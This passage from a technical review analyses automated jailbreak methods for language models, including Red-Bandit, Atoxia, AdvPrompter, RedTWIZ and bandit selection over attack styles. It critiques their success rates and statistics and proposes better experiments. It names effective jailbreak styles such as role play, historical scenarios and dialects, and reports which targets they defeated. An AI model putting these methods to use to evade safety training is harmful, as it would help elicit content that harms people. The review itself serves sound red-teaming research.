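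Training the attacker for a 7-billion-parameter target took about 16 hours on two A100 GPUs. Once trained, it generates a suffix in one or two seconds, while GCG and similar methods take between 20 minutes and several hours.

Atoxia works backwards from the reply. Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting AI Flaws*, gave a Mistral 7B model the harmful answer that the tester wants to elicit, and trained it to write a question together with the opening of an answer. The reward is

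r = ln P_target( desired answer | question, answer opening )

less the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Both attackers need the target's token probabilities during training, so they can reach closed models only by transfer.

Much of Atoxia's success comes from its format rather than its training. Du and colleagues also tested the attacker before fine-tuning, with GPT-4o as the judge. Within ten attempts, it succeeded on 87.5% of the AdvBench test goals against Mistral 7B, 75% against Vicuna 7B, 42.3% against Llama 2 7B and 69.2% against Llama 3 8B. After training, the figures were 98.1%, 84.6%, 48.1% and 68.3%. Comparing Red-Bandit with Atoxia therefore partly means comparing ten styles with answer openings, which none of Red-Bandit's experts is trained to use. A tester could add answer openings as an eleventh style.

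### AdvBench results

The table gives ASR@1 and ASR@10 on the 104 held-out goals, as Ziakas and colleagues report them.

| Target | AdvPrompter | Atoxia | Red-Bandit, ε-greedy | Red-Bandit, UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54.3% / 96.1% | 73.1% / 99.2% | 61.5% / 100% | 70.2% / 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 33.4% / 87.5% | 82.7% / 92.3% | 71.2% / 100% | 63.5% / 100% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 1.0% / 7.7% | 18.3% / 41.4% | 39.4% / 96.2% | 33.7% / 99.0% |
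| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.5% / 86.0% | 61.4% / 92.7% | 35.6% / 97.1% | 30.8% / 98.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.1% / 79.2% | 55.6% / 88.3% | 31.2% / 94.2% | 24.0% / 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% / 68.9% | 48.2% / 82.4% | 36.6% / 85.6% | 29.8% / 93.3% |

At ten attempts, both versions of Red-Bandit beat both competitors on every target. On Llama 2, the UCB version succeeded on 103 goals, more than twice Atoxia's 43. A stronger version of AdvPrompter, which starts from suffixes that worked on another model, reached 46.1%. The Mistral 7B results do little to distinguish the attacks, because almost any attack succeeds within ten attempts, including GCG at 99%.

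With one attempt, Atoxia beats both versions of Red-Bandit on every target except Llama 2. AdvPrompter also beats them on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

Ziakas and colleagues attribute the weak first attempts to exploration. With one attempt per goal, the selection rule makes only 104 choices in the whole test, too few for UCB to narrow its choices much. ε-greedy narrows its choices sooner and has a higher ASR@1 than UCB on five of the six targets.

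They add that real red-teaming campaigns use far more queries, which would let the rule approach the best expert's success rate even with one attempt per goal. That is plausible, but they did not test it. One test would be to let the rule learn on the other 416 AdvBench goals and then measure ASR@1 on the 104 test goals. This would show whether the best expert beats Atoxia. If it does not, the rule will not beat Atoxia either, however much it learns.

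### Why the ranking reverses

Red-Bandit starts behind because it explores. Explaining why it finishes ahead requires looking at how much a second attempt at the same goal resembles the first.

Suppose that each goal has its own probability of success, p, and that p averages m over all goals. The correlation between two attempts at the same goal runs from 0, when attempts are independent, to 1, when repeating an attempt is useless:

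ρ = Var(p) / ( m(1 − m) )

One can estimate ρ from ASR@1 and ASR@10 by assuming that p follows a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. Then m = a/(a + b), ρ = 1/(a + b + 1), and

ASR@10 = 1 − Π (b + i) / (a + b + i), for i from 0 to 9

If attempts were independent, Atoxia's 48.2% on GPT-4o would grow to 99.9% over ten attempts. The reported figure is 82.4%, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. UCB's 29.8% would grow to 97.1%, and the reported 93.3% implies a ρ of only about 0.06. Atoxia's attempts tend to succeed or fail together, whereas Red-Bandit's are nearly independent.

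The estimate for UCB is probably too low. The ten-attempt test gives UCB up to 1,040 rounds to learn from, so its average success rate per attempt should be higher than in the one-attempt test. If that rate were 40%, ρ would be about 0.17, still far below Atoxia's.

The likely cause is that Red-Bandit changes style between attempts. On GPT-4o, UCB used its most common style in 23.7% of attempts and each of the other nine in 7% to 10%, so ten attempts at a goal typically covered many styles. ε-greedy put 92% of its attempts into three styles. It did better than UCB at one attempt but reached only 85.6% at ten, which implies a ρ of about 0.26. At ten attempts, UCB succeeded on eight more of the 104 goals. This fits the argument that ASR@10 depends more on covering different goals than on finding the best expert. The evidence is suggestive at best, however, because the difference is small and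 ε-greedy was two points ahead on GPT-4o mini despite concentrating on two styles.

### HarmBench results

The HarmBench comparison covers six open models and adds two training-free competitors, PAIR and TAP. With 20 attempts per goal, UCB succeeded on 70.5% to 95% of goals, depending on the target, and lost only to GCG on Qwen 7B. ε-greedy also lost to GCG on Qwen 7B, and to AutoDAN on Vicuna 7B.

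With ten attempts, the results were more mixed. ε-greedy beat all competitors on three of the six targets. The largest gap was again on Llama 2 7B, where Red-Bandit reached 69%, GCG 20% and AutoDAN 0.5%.

The HarmBench results are better evidence than the AdvBench ones in that a trained classifier judges the replies. Red-Bandit's advantage on HarmBench depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. With ε-greedy, it wins nearly all the comparisons at the larger budget but only half of them when the budget is halved.

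Ziakas and colleagues note that Red-Bandit succeeded more often on Vicuna 13B and Qwen 14B than on the 7-billion-parameter versions. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to think a larger model in the same family is safer.

### Where the competitors' numbers come from

Ziakas and colleagues took the results for the AdvBench competitors from Du and colleagues instead of running the attacks themselves. Du and colleagues' own figures for GCG, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter match those of Paulus and colleagues. Reusing published results is common and saves a lot of computation, and Ziakas and colleagues used the same test split and keyword method to keep the comparison fair. The copied figures agree with the originals for the open models but not for the proprietary ones. The table compares the copied and original figures, with Atoxia and AdvPrompter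 both trained on Llama 2 7B in the original.

| Target and attacker | Red-Bandit's comparison | Original figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Atoxia | 61.4% / 92.7% | 83.7% / 93.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, Atoxia | 55.6% / 88.3% | 39.4% / 55.8% |
| GPT-4o, Atoxia | 48.2% / 82.4% | 41.4% / 66.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, AdvPrompter | 43.5% / 86.0% | 45.2% / 84.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, AdvPrompter | 35.1% / 79.2% | 2.9% / 19.2% |
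| GPT-4o, AdvPrompter | 27.8% / 68.9% | 6.7% / 15.4% |

Training Atoxia on Llama 3 8B instead gives 38.5% and 71.2% on GPT-4o, which does not match either. One test on 104 goals also cannot give 82.4%, because 85 successes make 81.7% and 86 make 82.7%. Ziakas and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

The errors mostly put Red-Bandit at a disadvantage. With the original figures, UCB's lead over Atoxia at ten attempts on GPT-4o grows from 11 to 27 percentage points, and Atoxia's ρ rises to about 0.63, so the reversal between one and ten attempts is sharper. Atoxia still wins at one attempt on all three proprietary models, and by more than before on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

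Another problem with the AutoDAN results is that two different methods have that name. Paulus and colleagues tested a gradient-based one, but Du and colleagues attribute the same numbers to the genetic search of Liu, Xu and colleagues, and Ziakas and colleagues do the same. This is why AutoDAN appears with a 1% success rate against Llama 2 on AdvBench, although Liu, Xu and colleagues reported 61% for their own search. Red-Bandit's AdvBench comparison therefore does not show how it compares with the genetic method.

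GCG and the gradient-based AutoDAN also appear only in their universal form, which uses one suffix for every goal. Optimising a separate suffix for each goal is much more effective. Against Llama 2, it raised GCG's single-attempt success on the training goals from 0.3% to 23.7%. Paulus and colleagues had good reason to leave the individual form out of their results on test goals, since their attacker has to handle new goals without further optimisation. But Red-Bandit learns from the target's replies during the test, so it would have been fair to compare it with a competitor that does the same.

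Red-Bandit uses only text, so it works with less access than its AdvBench competitors, which use the open targets' gradients or token probabilities.

### Perplexity, uncertainty and old targets

Red-Bandit's perplexity on AdvBench is between 1.85 and 3.50, compared with 4.53 to 54.42 for Atoxia and 12.09 to 86.80 for AdvPrompter. These numbers are not comparable because the three teams scored different text. For AdvPrompter, Paulus and colleagues scored only the suffix, using the base version of Llama 2 7B. For Atoxia, Du and colleagues scored the question and answer opening, given the desired answer. For Red-Bandit, Ziakas and colleagues scored the whole prompt with their own trained attacker, and a model tends to give its own writing low perplexity. In their ablation, they used the original Mistral 7B instead, and Red-Bandit's perplexity was still only 2.62. But they built the experts from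 Mistral 7B, and its prompts had a perplexity of 2.45 before any training. The low scores therefore come mostly from scoring Mistral's text with Mistral. Red-Bandit's published examples do read like ordinary prose. Scoring every attacker's full prompts with one unrelated model would settle how they compare.

Ziakas and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, whereas Paulus and colleagues averaged three training runs. We can still estimate the uncertainty from the number of goals. UCB's 97 successes out of 104 on GPT-4o give a 95% interval of roughly 87% to 97%. If Atoxia's copied figure is accurate, UCB's 11-point lead over it has an interval of about 2 to 20 points. On GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, the intervals for the difference at ten attempts include zero.

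These intervals treat the two attackers' results as independent. Because both attacked the same goals, a goal-by-goal analysis could be more precise. However, the intervals leave out two sources of variation. Retraining the experts could produce better or worse ones, and an early run of successes could lead the rule to choose a different style. Running the test several times with the goals in different orders would be an easy way to measure the second, because it needs no training.

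The targets are also several generations old. The open models in the AdvBench comparison date from 2023, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from 2024. Varied styles got past the safety training of that period, but the same ten styles may not work on a model from 2026, whose developers have had years to train against role play and invented historical settings.

### Diagnosing a target's weaknesses

Ziakas and colleagues propose that a selection rule's choices reveal a target's weaknesses. If so, UCB and ε-greedy should favour the same styles against that target. The table gives the two styles each rule used most and their shares of all attempts in the ten-attempt test.

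| Target | UCB | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hypotheticals 17.2%, authority manipulation 16.9% | Hypotheticals 75.7%, slang 10.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Historical scenarios 34.7%, role play 14.0% | Uncommon dialects 71.3%, hypotheticals 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Historical scenarios 22.7%, word play 11.2% | Uncommon dialects 45.6%, historical scenarios 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | Historical scenarios 23.7%, role play and word play 10.2% each | Slang 45.8%, historical scenarios 24.3% |

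The two rules agree on the favourite style for one target out of four. If they picked favourites at random from the ten styles, they would agree on at least one target about a third of the time. When all ten styles are ranked by use, the rank correlations between the rules are about 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, in the order of the table, all below the roughly 0.65 needed for significance at the 5% level with ten styles. This test is harsh on ε-greedy, which uses most styles only in its occasional random picks, so their order is largely chance. But the same chance ordering affects a tester who uses the shares to diagnose a target.

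GPT-3.5 Turbo is the clearest conflict. UCB's shares contain more information than they seem to, because the rule keeps the experts' scores roughly equal. If it used expert i in nᵢ of T rounds, the difference between two experts' average rewards is approximately

r̄ᵢ − r̄ⱼ ≈ c · √(ln T) · ( 1/√nⱼ − 1/√nᵢ )

With c = √2 and T = 1,040, UCB used historical scenarios about 361 times and uncommon dialects about 107 times, which implies that the success rate of historical scenarios, as judged by Llama Guard, was about 16 percentage points higher. ε-greedy, which mostly picks the expert with the highest average, used dialects about 742 times and historical scenarios about 59 times. Dialects must therefore have had the higher average for most of that run, the reverse of the order in the UCB run.

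The way ε-greedy gathers data may explain this. It tends to use its current top-ranked expert for every attempt at a goal, so most of those 59 attempts could come from six or seven goals. If these goals happened to be difficult, the expert would look weak, and ε-greedy would seldom select it again.

The paper's written diagnoses do not follow a consistent rule. Ziakas and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 Turbo as vulnerable to uncommon dialects and hypotheticals, which ε-greedy selected most often. They describe GPT-4o as most affected by historical scenarios and role play, which UCB selected most often, although role play tied with word play and ε-greedy used slang most. For Llama 3.1 8B, they name hypotheticals and authority manipulation, again based on UCB. By the formula above, technical terms are less than four points behind hypotheticals in UCB's data, a gap well within the margin of error.

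Even a reliable ranking would depend on the experts as much as on the target. UCB favours historical scenarios most on all three OpenAI models. These models may share a weakness, or the historical expert may have turned out well in training and the misspelling expert badly. To call a weakness specific to one model, a tester has to show that the same expert does unusually well on that model compared with others.

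For a usable diagnosis, repeated runs of the same rule would need to agree before agreement between rules means much. If all ten styles were equally effective and a tester ran the same rule five times with the goals shuffled, the same style would come out on top in at least four runs less than once in 200 tries. The tester could confirm such a result by giving every style the same number of attempts, but that test could also identify the most effective style without the rule. The rule's choices are therefore useful mainly when a tester has already run Red-Bandit for another purpose and wants a hint about which styles to examine.

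### Other systems that learn what to choose

Related systems select among options other than trained attackers. Ziakas and colleagues cite earlier work by Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in which a bandit selects query categories that shift the context of a conversation and gradually weaken the target's safeguards.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues), presented at the same 2026 conference as Red-Bandit, keeps one attacker and selects its instructions. The system combines harmful requests and tactics that crowdworkers wrote, and trains the selection mechanism for success and diversity. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes the mechanism as a contextual bandit that takes embeddings of the candidate texts, predicts which combinations will succeed, and updates after each verdict. Because it learns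 from the meaning of the texts, a success with one tactic also raises its estimate for similar tactics, including untried ones. Red-Bandit learns about each expert separately, so a success with slang does not change its estimate for dialects.

Zymet and colleagues can also add a tactic by adding a text, without any training. Whether trained experts are worth the extra training depends on how much better their attacks are than those of one attacker given well-chosen instructions. Red-Bandit's benchmark comparisons with AdvPrompter and Atoxia don't measure this, because neither of those attackers receives style instructions. An outside group could run the missing comparison with fairly modest resources, since Ziakas and colleagues publish their hyperparameters and instruction template and did all their training and testing on a single A100 GPU.

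## Experiments that isolate the effect of selection

Comparing Red-Bandit with AdvPrompter or Atoxia tests Red-Bandit's trained experts and its selection rule together. Measuring the rule alone requires keeping the attackers fixed and changing only how the system chooses among them. *Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies routing among LoRA experts outside red-teaming, applies the same principle by giving all its routing methods one shared pool of trained experts. Itets each method train its own experts only in a separate comparison, because a better score there could come from better experts or better routing.

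The usual baseline is uniform choice, which gives every attacker the same chance or uses them in turn. Its success rate per attempt is the average of the attackers' success rates. A rule that ignores the content of the goal can at best match the best single attacker, so one can express its benefit as a share of the possible gain:

(rule − uniform) / (best − uniform)

In the earlier example, uniform choice succeeds 9.5% of the time and the best expert succeeds 50% of the time. UCB1 reaches an estimated 34% after 1,000 rounds, achieving about 60% of the possible gain over uniform choice.

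### Red-Bandit with and without its bandit

Ziakas and colleagues tested four versions of Red-Bandit against Llama 3.1 8B, allowing one attempt per goal and judging responses by keyword matching. Two versions used the untrained base model, Mistral-7B, with an instruction that named the style, and the other two used the trained experts. In each pair, one version chose uniformly at random among the ten styles and the other used ε-greedy.

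| Attacker | Uniform choice | ε-greedy | Gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.5% | 50.9% | 12.4 points |
| Trained experts | 55.8% | 58.7% | 2.9 points |
| Gain from training | 17.3 points | 7.8 points | |

All four percentages are consistent with a test set of 104 goals, so the rule gained 13 goals with the untrained attacker and three with the trained experts.

A difference of three goals is too small to establish that the rule helps. Treating the two results as independent gives a 95% interval for the gain of about −11 to +16 points. Both versions attacked the same goals, so a goal-by-goal comparison could be more precise, but it could not establish a gain either. In the most favourable case, the two versions would differ on only three goals, all won by the bandit. If the rule made no difference, the same version would still win all three a quarter of the time.

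Ziakas and colleagues conclude that training and the bandit both contribute substantially. The evidence for training is fairly good, since its gain under uniform choice has an interval of about 4 to 31 points. The evidence for the bandit is suggestive, since its gain with the untrained attacker has an interval of −1 to 26 points. The data also do not establish that training makes the bandit redundant, because the difference between the two gains has a margin of error of 19 points.

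If the pattern is real, one explanation is that training mainly improves the weaker styles. Suppose ε-greedy gave its favourite style 60% of the attempts and split the rest evenly, which fits the style entropies of 0.65 and 0.67. The favourite would have been about 22 points better than the average style without training and 5 points better with it. That puts the favourite at about 61% in both cases, so training would have raised the average without improving the best style.

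The untrained attacker with the rule succeeded on 53 goals, and the trained experts without it succeeded on 58. A tester without the resources to train ten experts might therefore get much of the benefit by choosing well among ten instructions.

The ablation tests only ε-greedy on one target, although Ziakas and colleagues propose UCB as the selection rule. It also omits the ten-attempt setting, where Red-Bandit has its best results and the selection rule may have little left to add. If repeated attempts at a goal have a correlation of 0.17, the higher of the two estimates for UCB on GPT-4o, then choosing uniformly among experts that succeed 55.8% of the time would already succeed on about 98% of goals within ten attempts. Red-Bandit's lead at ten attempts could then come almost entirely from having ten effective and varied experts.

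### Seventy known attacks

Shukla and colleagues tested selection rules with far more data. Their arms are 70 publicly known ways of rewriting a request. None were trained for the experiment, so a difference between two rules can come only from the rules. The targets are 15 open-weight models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters.

Shukla and colleagues collected a verdict for every combination of attack, request and model, almost 12 million in all. As in HarmBench, a given prompt always gets the same reply, so every selection rule can run on the recorded verdicts as if it were querying the target. Each run takes less than 30 seconds, but they estimate that reproducing the verdicts would take about 107,000 GPU-hours.

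Each rule learned from one attempt at each of 9,036 requests. It then stopped learning and chose attacks for 1,239 new ones. Averaged over the models and three runs, Thompson sampling beat uniform choice by 37 points and EXP3 beat it by 27. In a variant of the experiment, the rules learned on five subject areas, such as finance and healthcare, and were tested on a sixth:

| Rule | What it uses | Average success |
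|---|---|---|
| Randomised weighted majority | Results of all 70 attacks in every round | 86.2% |
| Thompson sampling | Result of the chosen attack | 84.6% |
| EXP3 | Result of the chosen attack | 73.0% |
| LinUCB | Result of the chosen attack and an embedding of the prompt | 69.7% |
| SquareCB | Same as LinUCB | 54.1% |
| LinearCB | Same as LinUCB | 47.2% |

Subtracting the reported gains from these averages puts uniform choice at roughly 47%. This figure is approximate because the averages in the variant differ from those in the main experiment by up to six points. Randomised weighted majority is impractical because it needs 70 queries per request, but it shows how much a rule could learn with complete information. By that standard, Thompson sampling achieved nearly all of the possible gain.

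Uniform choice is a weak baseline here because the library contains many poor attacks. The targets complied with 44% of the requests when no attack was used, so a randomly chosen attack helped very little. Only 16 of the 70 attacks averaged at least 60%. Much of the 37-point gain therefore comes from learning which attacks to avoid. This would matter less with ten experts all trained to succeed.

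The rest comes from differences between targets. The best single attack averaged about 73% across the models, while Thompson sampling did better by settling on different attacks for different models. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, Thompson sampling succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 6% for an attack that was among the strongest on other models. This is good evidence that the choice of attack should depend on the target.

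Shukla and colleagues also removed the 60 attacks with the highest averages and kept the worst ten. Several selection rules still reached about 50%, while uniform choice fell to about 20%. The gain is therefore still around 30 points with ten arms, the same number as in Red-Bandit. But uniform choice among these ten attacks did much worse than using no attack, so they hardly resemble a set of trained experts.

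### The length of exploration

When the rules had to learn on the 1,239 test requests, without an exploration phase, those that learn only from the chosen attack's result became significantly less successful, but randomised weighted majority did about as well as before. The loss therefore came from having too few results per attack. A rule has an average of 129 attempts per attack to learn from with the exploration phase, and only 18 without it.

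Red-Bandit's ablation allowed about ten attempts per expert, fewer than in the condition where Shukla and colleagues saw a large drop, although ten arms are easier to tell apart than 70. The ten-attempt benchmark allows up to 104 attempts per expert, so its selection rule has a much better chance to learn.

A tester could do most of the exploring on a smaller model from the same family as the target, where one exists. EXP3 learned on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and then reached 87% on the 27-billion-parameter version, two points less than when it learned on the larger model directly. Transfer to commercial models is less certain. In a small trial, choices learned on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 21% of the time on xAI's Grok, but Shukla and colleagues report no uniform baseline for comparison.

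### Budgeted brute force

A simple alternative to Thompson sampling is brute force, which tries every attack on the same small set of requests and keeps the most successful one. A budget of about 9,000 queries allows each of 70 attacks to be tried on 129 requests. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky set of requests could favour a poor attack. For Llama 3.1 70B, they constructed an ordering in which the first 129 requests favoured a poor attack. With this ordering, brute force succeeded on 5.1% of the test requests and Thompson sampling on 67.2%.

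This comparison is unfair to brute force. Shukla and colleagues chose the ordering to defeat it, and brute force used only the misleading requests, while Thompson sampling learned from thousands more. A tester can avoid the problem by shuffling the requests. With 129 results per attack, the standard error of each success rate is at most 4.4 percentage points, so after shuffling, brute force would rarely choose an attack far below the best. Shukla and colleagues argue that bandit guarantees hold even for adversarial orderings, which is true of EXP3 but not of Thompson sampling, whose guarantee assumes fixed success rates. They report no average result for brute force on shuffled requests, so their experiment does not show that a bandit does better than testing all attacks equally and then committing to the one that scored highest.

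### Why context did not help

LinUCB, SquareCB and LinearCB did worse than Thompson sampling, even though they use the text of the request and the attack and Thompson sampling does not. Shukla and colleagues say the reason is not entirely clear, but they suspect an interaction between the embeddings and the method that predicts success from them.

Their published settings suggest a simpler reason for SquareCB. It picks each attack other than its current favourite with probability

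1 / ( μ + λ · gap )

where the gap is the difference in predicted success rate between the favourite and that attack. The settings are μ = 70 and, by the formula that Shukla and colleagues give, λ ≈ 58. Even if SquareCB predicted certain success for one attack and certain failure for the other 69, it would still pick one of the 69 about 54% of the time. It keeps these probabilities during the final test, when exploring no longer has any benefit. LinearCB uses a similar formula and would pick other attacks at least 30% of the time. LinUCB always takes its highest-scoring attack, and it did best of the three.

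How the rules represent attacks may also matter. LinUCB fits a separate model for each attack, while SquareCB and LinearCB use one linear model for all 70 and must identify a good attack from 20 or 32 numbers that summarise the prompt. Context may also have been of little use, since leaving the tested subject area out of the exploration phase changed average success by at most six points. Which attack works best seems to depend more on the target than on the subject of the request. The poor results of SquareCB and LinearCB are therefore weak evidence against using context with trained experts.

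### More than one attempt

Shukla and colleagues also let each rule try several different attacks on the same request. Two attempts raised success by up to 19 points and five by up to 36, and the best average reached 97%. The learned rules still beat uniform choice, but by less than with one attempt. This is consistent with extra attempts making up for a poor first choice, and is another reason to expect selection to help less at ASR@10 than at ASR@1.

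### Seven strategies in a competition

Horal and colleagues built RedTWIZ for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which some teams attacked coding assistants that other teams had made safer. Its arms are multi-turn attack strategies. Most of them prompt a language model, but one, Red-DAT, steers the attacker with a small trained network. After the stage in which all strategies were used equally, the selection rule, called the planner, chose the strategies for 200 conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives successes out of attempts in those 200 conversations.

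| Strategy | Equal use | ε-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating coding requests | 16/29 | 5/6 | 3/4 | 0/0 |
| Escalating security questions | 23/29 | 8/9 | 30/35 | 15/22 |
| Code completion | 24/28 | 126/147 | 51/57 | 105/121 |
| Code translation | 27/29 | 9/11 | 23/28 | 2/2 |
| RedTreez, a tree of conversation moves | 25/28 | 8/10 | 11/13 | 0/0 |
| Red-DAT | 24/29 | 4/7 | 30/36 | 22/27 |
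| MRT-Ferret, another multi-turn method | 25/28 | 10/10 | 20/27 | 24/28 |
| Total | 164/200 | 170/200 | 168/200 | 168/200 |

Horal and colleagues report a total of 156 successes, or 78%, for equal use, but their rows add up to 164, or 82%. With the corrected total, the adaptive planners gained two or three percentage points over equal use, well within the margin of error of about seven points. Six of the seven strategies succeeded in roughly 80% to 90% of attempts under equal use, so a planner could gain little except by avoiding the weakest one.

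The selection methods differ much more in how they allocated conversations than in their total successes. ε-greedy used code completion for 147 of its 200 conversations, almost exactly the share expected if that strategy had ranked first throughout, since ε-greedy explored 30% of the time. Thompson sampling never used RedTreez, although RedTreez succeeded in 25 of 28 attempts when all strategies were used equally. Omitting it barely reduced the number of successes, but a tester who treated the allocation as a measure of Llama's weaknesses would wrongly conclude that Llama resists RedTreez.

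The results for all three targets show when adaptive choice helps:

| Planner | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal use | 82% (printed as 78%) | 29% | 80% |
| ε-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

On Claude, Thompson sampling gained 41.5 points, well beyond the margin of error of about nine. On Nova Pro, the gains of 5 to 7.5 points are about the smallest that 200 conversations can detect. Horal and colleagues say all the adaptive planners significantly outperformed equal use, but only the Claude results clearly support this.

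The strategies' success rates probably differed more on Claude. When Horal and colleagues tested strategies separately, escalating coding requests succeeded against Claude 31.5% of the time and RedTreez up to 66%. They had also built RedTreez's tree from conversations with this version of Claude, so that strategy was already adapted to the target.

A second planner chose among ten categories of malicious software and cyberattack. ε-greedy did best, at 87.5%, compared with 84% for equal use. If each figure is based on 200 conversations, the difference is about one standard error, which is too small to justify preferring ε-greedy.

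### What tournament play adds

In the second tournament, RedTWIZ used UCB against five specially trained defenders, with 200 attacks on each. Under Amazon's annotation guidelines, its success rates were 30%, 23.5%, 47.5%, 66% and 15.5%. The success rate of code translation alone ranged from 16.2% against one defender to 76.7% against another, although all the defenders started from the same base system. Large changes in the ranking of strategies make selection worthwhile, but offline tests on general-purpose models did not show how much safety training can change that ranking.

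The tournament also shows that a planner can favour a less successful strategy. Against the first defender, UCB used escalating coding requests 111 times, with a 25.2% success rate, but used code translation only 69 times, with a 43.5% success rate. Its most-used strategy had the highest success rate against only two of the five defenders. This may be because the planner learned from Horal and colleagues' judges, while the official results were based on Amazon's annotation. The judge they chose for malicious code was right in 79.3% of test cases.

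The tournaments cannot show how much RedTWIZ's planner helped, because they had no control in which the strategies were used equally. RedTWIZ's overall score rose from 27.83% in the first tournament to 34.93% in the second, when Horal and colleagues introduced the planner, but they also increased the number of strategies from four to seven. The score fell to 12.29% in the third tournament as the defenders improved, despite a second planner for categories. To isolate the planner's effect, they would have had to use the strategies equally for a random half of the attacks on each defender.

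*Efficient Jailbreak Attack Sequences on Large Language Models* (Ramesh, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) also applies a bandit algorithm to conversations, using it to choose how to shift the context. Its main results compare whole attack methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the selection rule.

### Choosing among millions of instructions

Adaptive Instruction Composition, by Zymet and colleagues, combines one of 50,500 harmful requests with one of 13,311 tactics. This gives a single attacker about 672 million possible instructions, far more than it can try. No selection rule could learn about each combination separately, so context is essential here, though it was optional with 70 attacks.

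In each trial, the system draws 500 random combinations. Its contextual bandit, a neural network with 2,201 weights, scores them using a form of Thompson sampling, and the attacker gets the highest-scoring combination. The system blocks combinations that have already succeeded, so it has to find new ones.

Zymet and colleagues compared the bandit with WildTeaming, an earlier method that combines requests and tactics at random. Both methods used the same attacker, judge and collection of texts for 10,000 trials. One version of the bandit explored widely, and another concentrated on what had worked. Each cell gives the success rate, the number of distinct requests among the successes, and the mean cosine similarity between those requests, where a higher value means less variety.

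| Target | Random combination | Exploratory bandit | Exploitative bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2%; 2,408; 0.168 | 36.3%; 3,021; 0.152 | 56.7%; 2,613; 0.237 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8%; 864; 0.146 | 15.5%; 1,321; 0.152 | 45.0%; 1,052; 0.240 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3%; 1,763; 0.164 | 24.7%; 2,240; 0.155 | 55.8%; 1,900; 0.240 |

The smallest gain, 6.4 points, is far outside sampling error with 10,000 trials. Zymet and colleagues report one run per setting, so the variation between runs is unknown. But the ranking is the same on all three targets.

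The exploitative bandit's lead over random combination is much larger in successes than in distinct requests. On Llama 3 70B, it had 4,500 successes to random combination's 876, but reached only 188 more distinct requests. The exploratory bandit had 1,552 successes and reached 457 more. The exploratory version therefore better suits a tester who wants to know how many kinds of request a target will answer, despite its lower success rate. Zymet and colleagues present this as a trade-off that users can set with one parameter, and point out that quickly finding a target's main weaknesses may be worth the lost variety.

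The exploitative bandit's successful requests also became more similar as it learned. On Mistral 7B, their similarity rose from 0.147 in the first 500 successes to 0.332 at the end of the run, while it stayed near 0.15 for the exploratory version. A selection rule can therefore produce something like mode collapse even though the attacker's weights never change. Using three tactics per instruction reduced the problem. On Llama 3.3 70B, an exploitative bandit with three tactics had fewer successes (3,711 instead of 5,579), but they covered more distinct requests (2,725 instead of 1,900).

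Zymet and colleagues' bandit chose the request as well as the tactic, and it concentrated on certain requests while still using a wide range of tactics. They infer that the targets' safeguards depend more on the type of request than on the tactic. Much of the improvement may therefore come from asking for things that the target readily provides. Red-Bandit cannot improve in this way, because the benchmark fixes the goal and the selection rule chooses only the style.

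A separate HarmBench test fixed the requests and let the bandit choose only the tactic, after 10,000 training trials. Within 150 attempts per goal, the bandit succeeded on every goal against Mistral 7B and on 93.4% against Llama 3 70B. Zymet and colleagues compare these results with other attack methods but not with choosing tactics at random, which would also have many chances to succeed in 150 attempts. Without that comparison, the test doesn't isolate the effect of selection, although it is the one that most resembles Red-Bandit's setting.

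Some of what the bandit learned applied to more than one target. The exploitative version trained on Llama 3 70B succeeded 55.5% of the time on Mistral 7B without further learning, almost as often as the version trained on Mistral (56.7%). The version trained on Mistral succeeded 25.4% of the time on Llama, compared with 45.0% for the version trained on Llama and 8.8% for random combination. These comparisons favour the transferred versions, because the 56.7% and 45.0% include the early trials when the bandit was still learning. Even so, because some learning transfers, a gain over random choice does not prove that a selection rule has found a weakness specific to its target.

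### What carries over to trained experts

How much selection can help depends on how much the attackers differ. Selection helped most where many options were poor, as in the library of 70 attacks, or where a target resisted some strategies much better than others, as Claude did. Training each expert to succeed probably reduces these differences. If ten experts' success rates followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five points, the best would be about eight points above the average, and a selection rule would lose part of that gain to exploration. A gain of a few points, as in Red-Bandit's ablation, would then be expected even from a rule that worked well.

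Having more attackers to choose from raises the possible gain but requires more exploration. With the same spread, the best of 70 attackers would be about 12 points above the average, compared with eight for the best of ten, but a selection rule would need seven times as many attempts to try each equally often. Sharing information between similar options can reduce the number of attempts needed, as in Adaptive Instruction Composition. With only ten attackers, a tester can simply try each one a hundred times.

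The results on exploration should carry over most directly to trained attackers, because a selection rule uses only successes and failures, regardless of whether the attackers are trained. Around ten attempts per expert are too few for reliable selection unless the experts differ greatly. A tester who expects to test a target again should keep the record from the first test and reuse it if the target has not changed.

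### The missing experiment

Red-Bandit's ablation appears to be the only published comparison of adaptive and uniform choice among separately trained experts. A better test could use the method of Shukla and colleagues and record the results before comparing any selection rules. Ten experts, 200 goals, ten prompts per expert and goal, and ten targets would produce 200,000 verdicts. At one cent per attempt, they would cost $2,000 to collect. The test needs several prompts per expert and goal because an expert, unlike a fixed attack, writes a different prompt each time.

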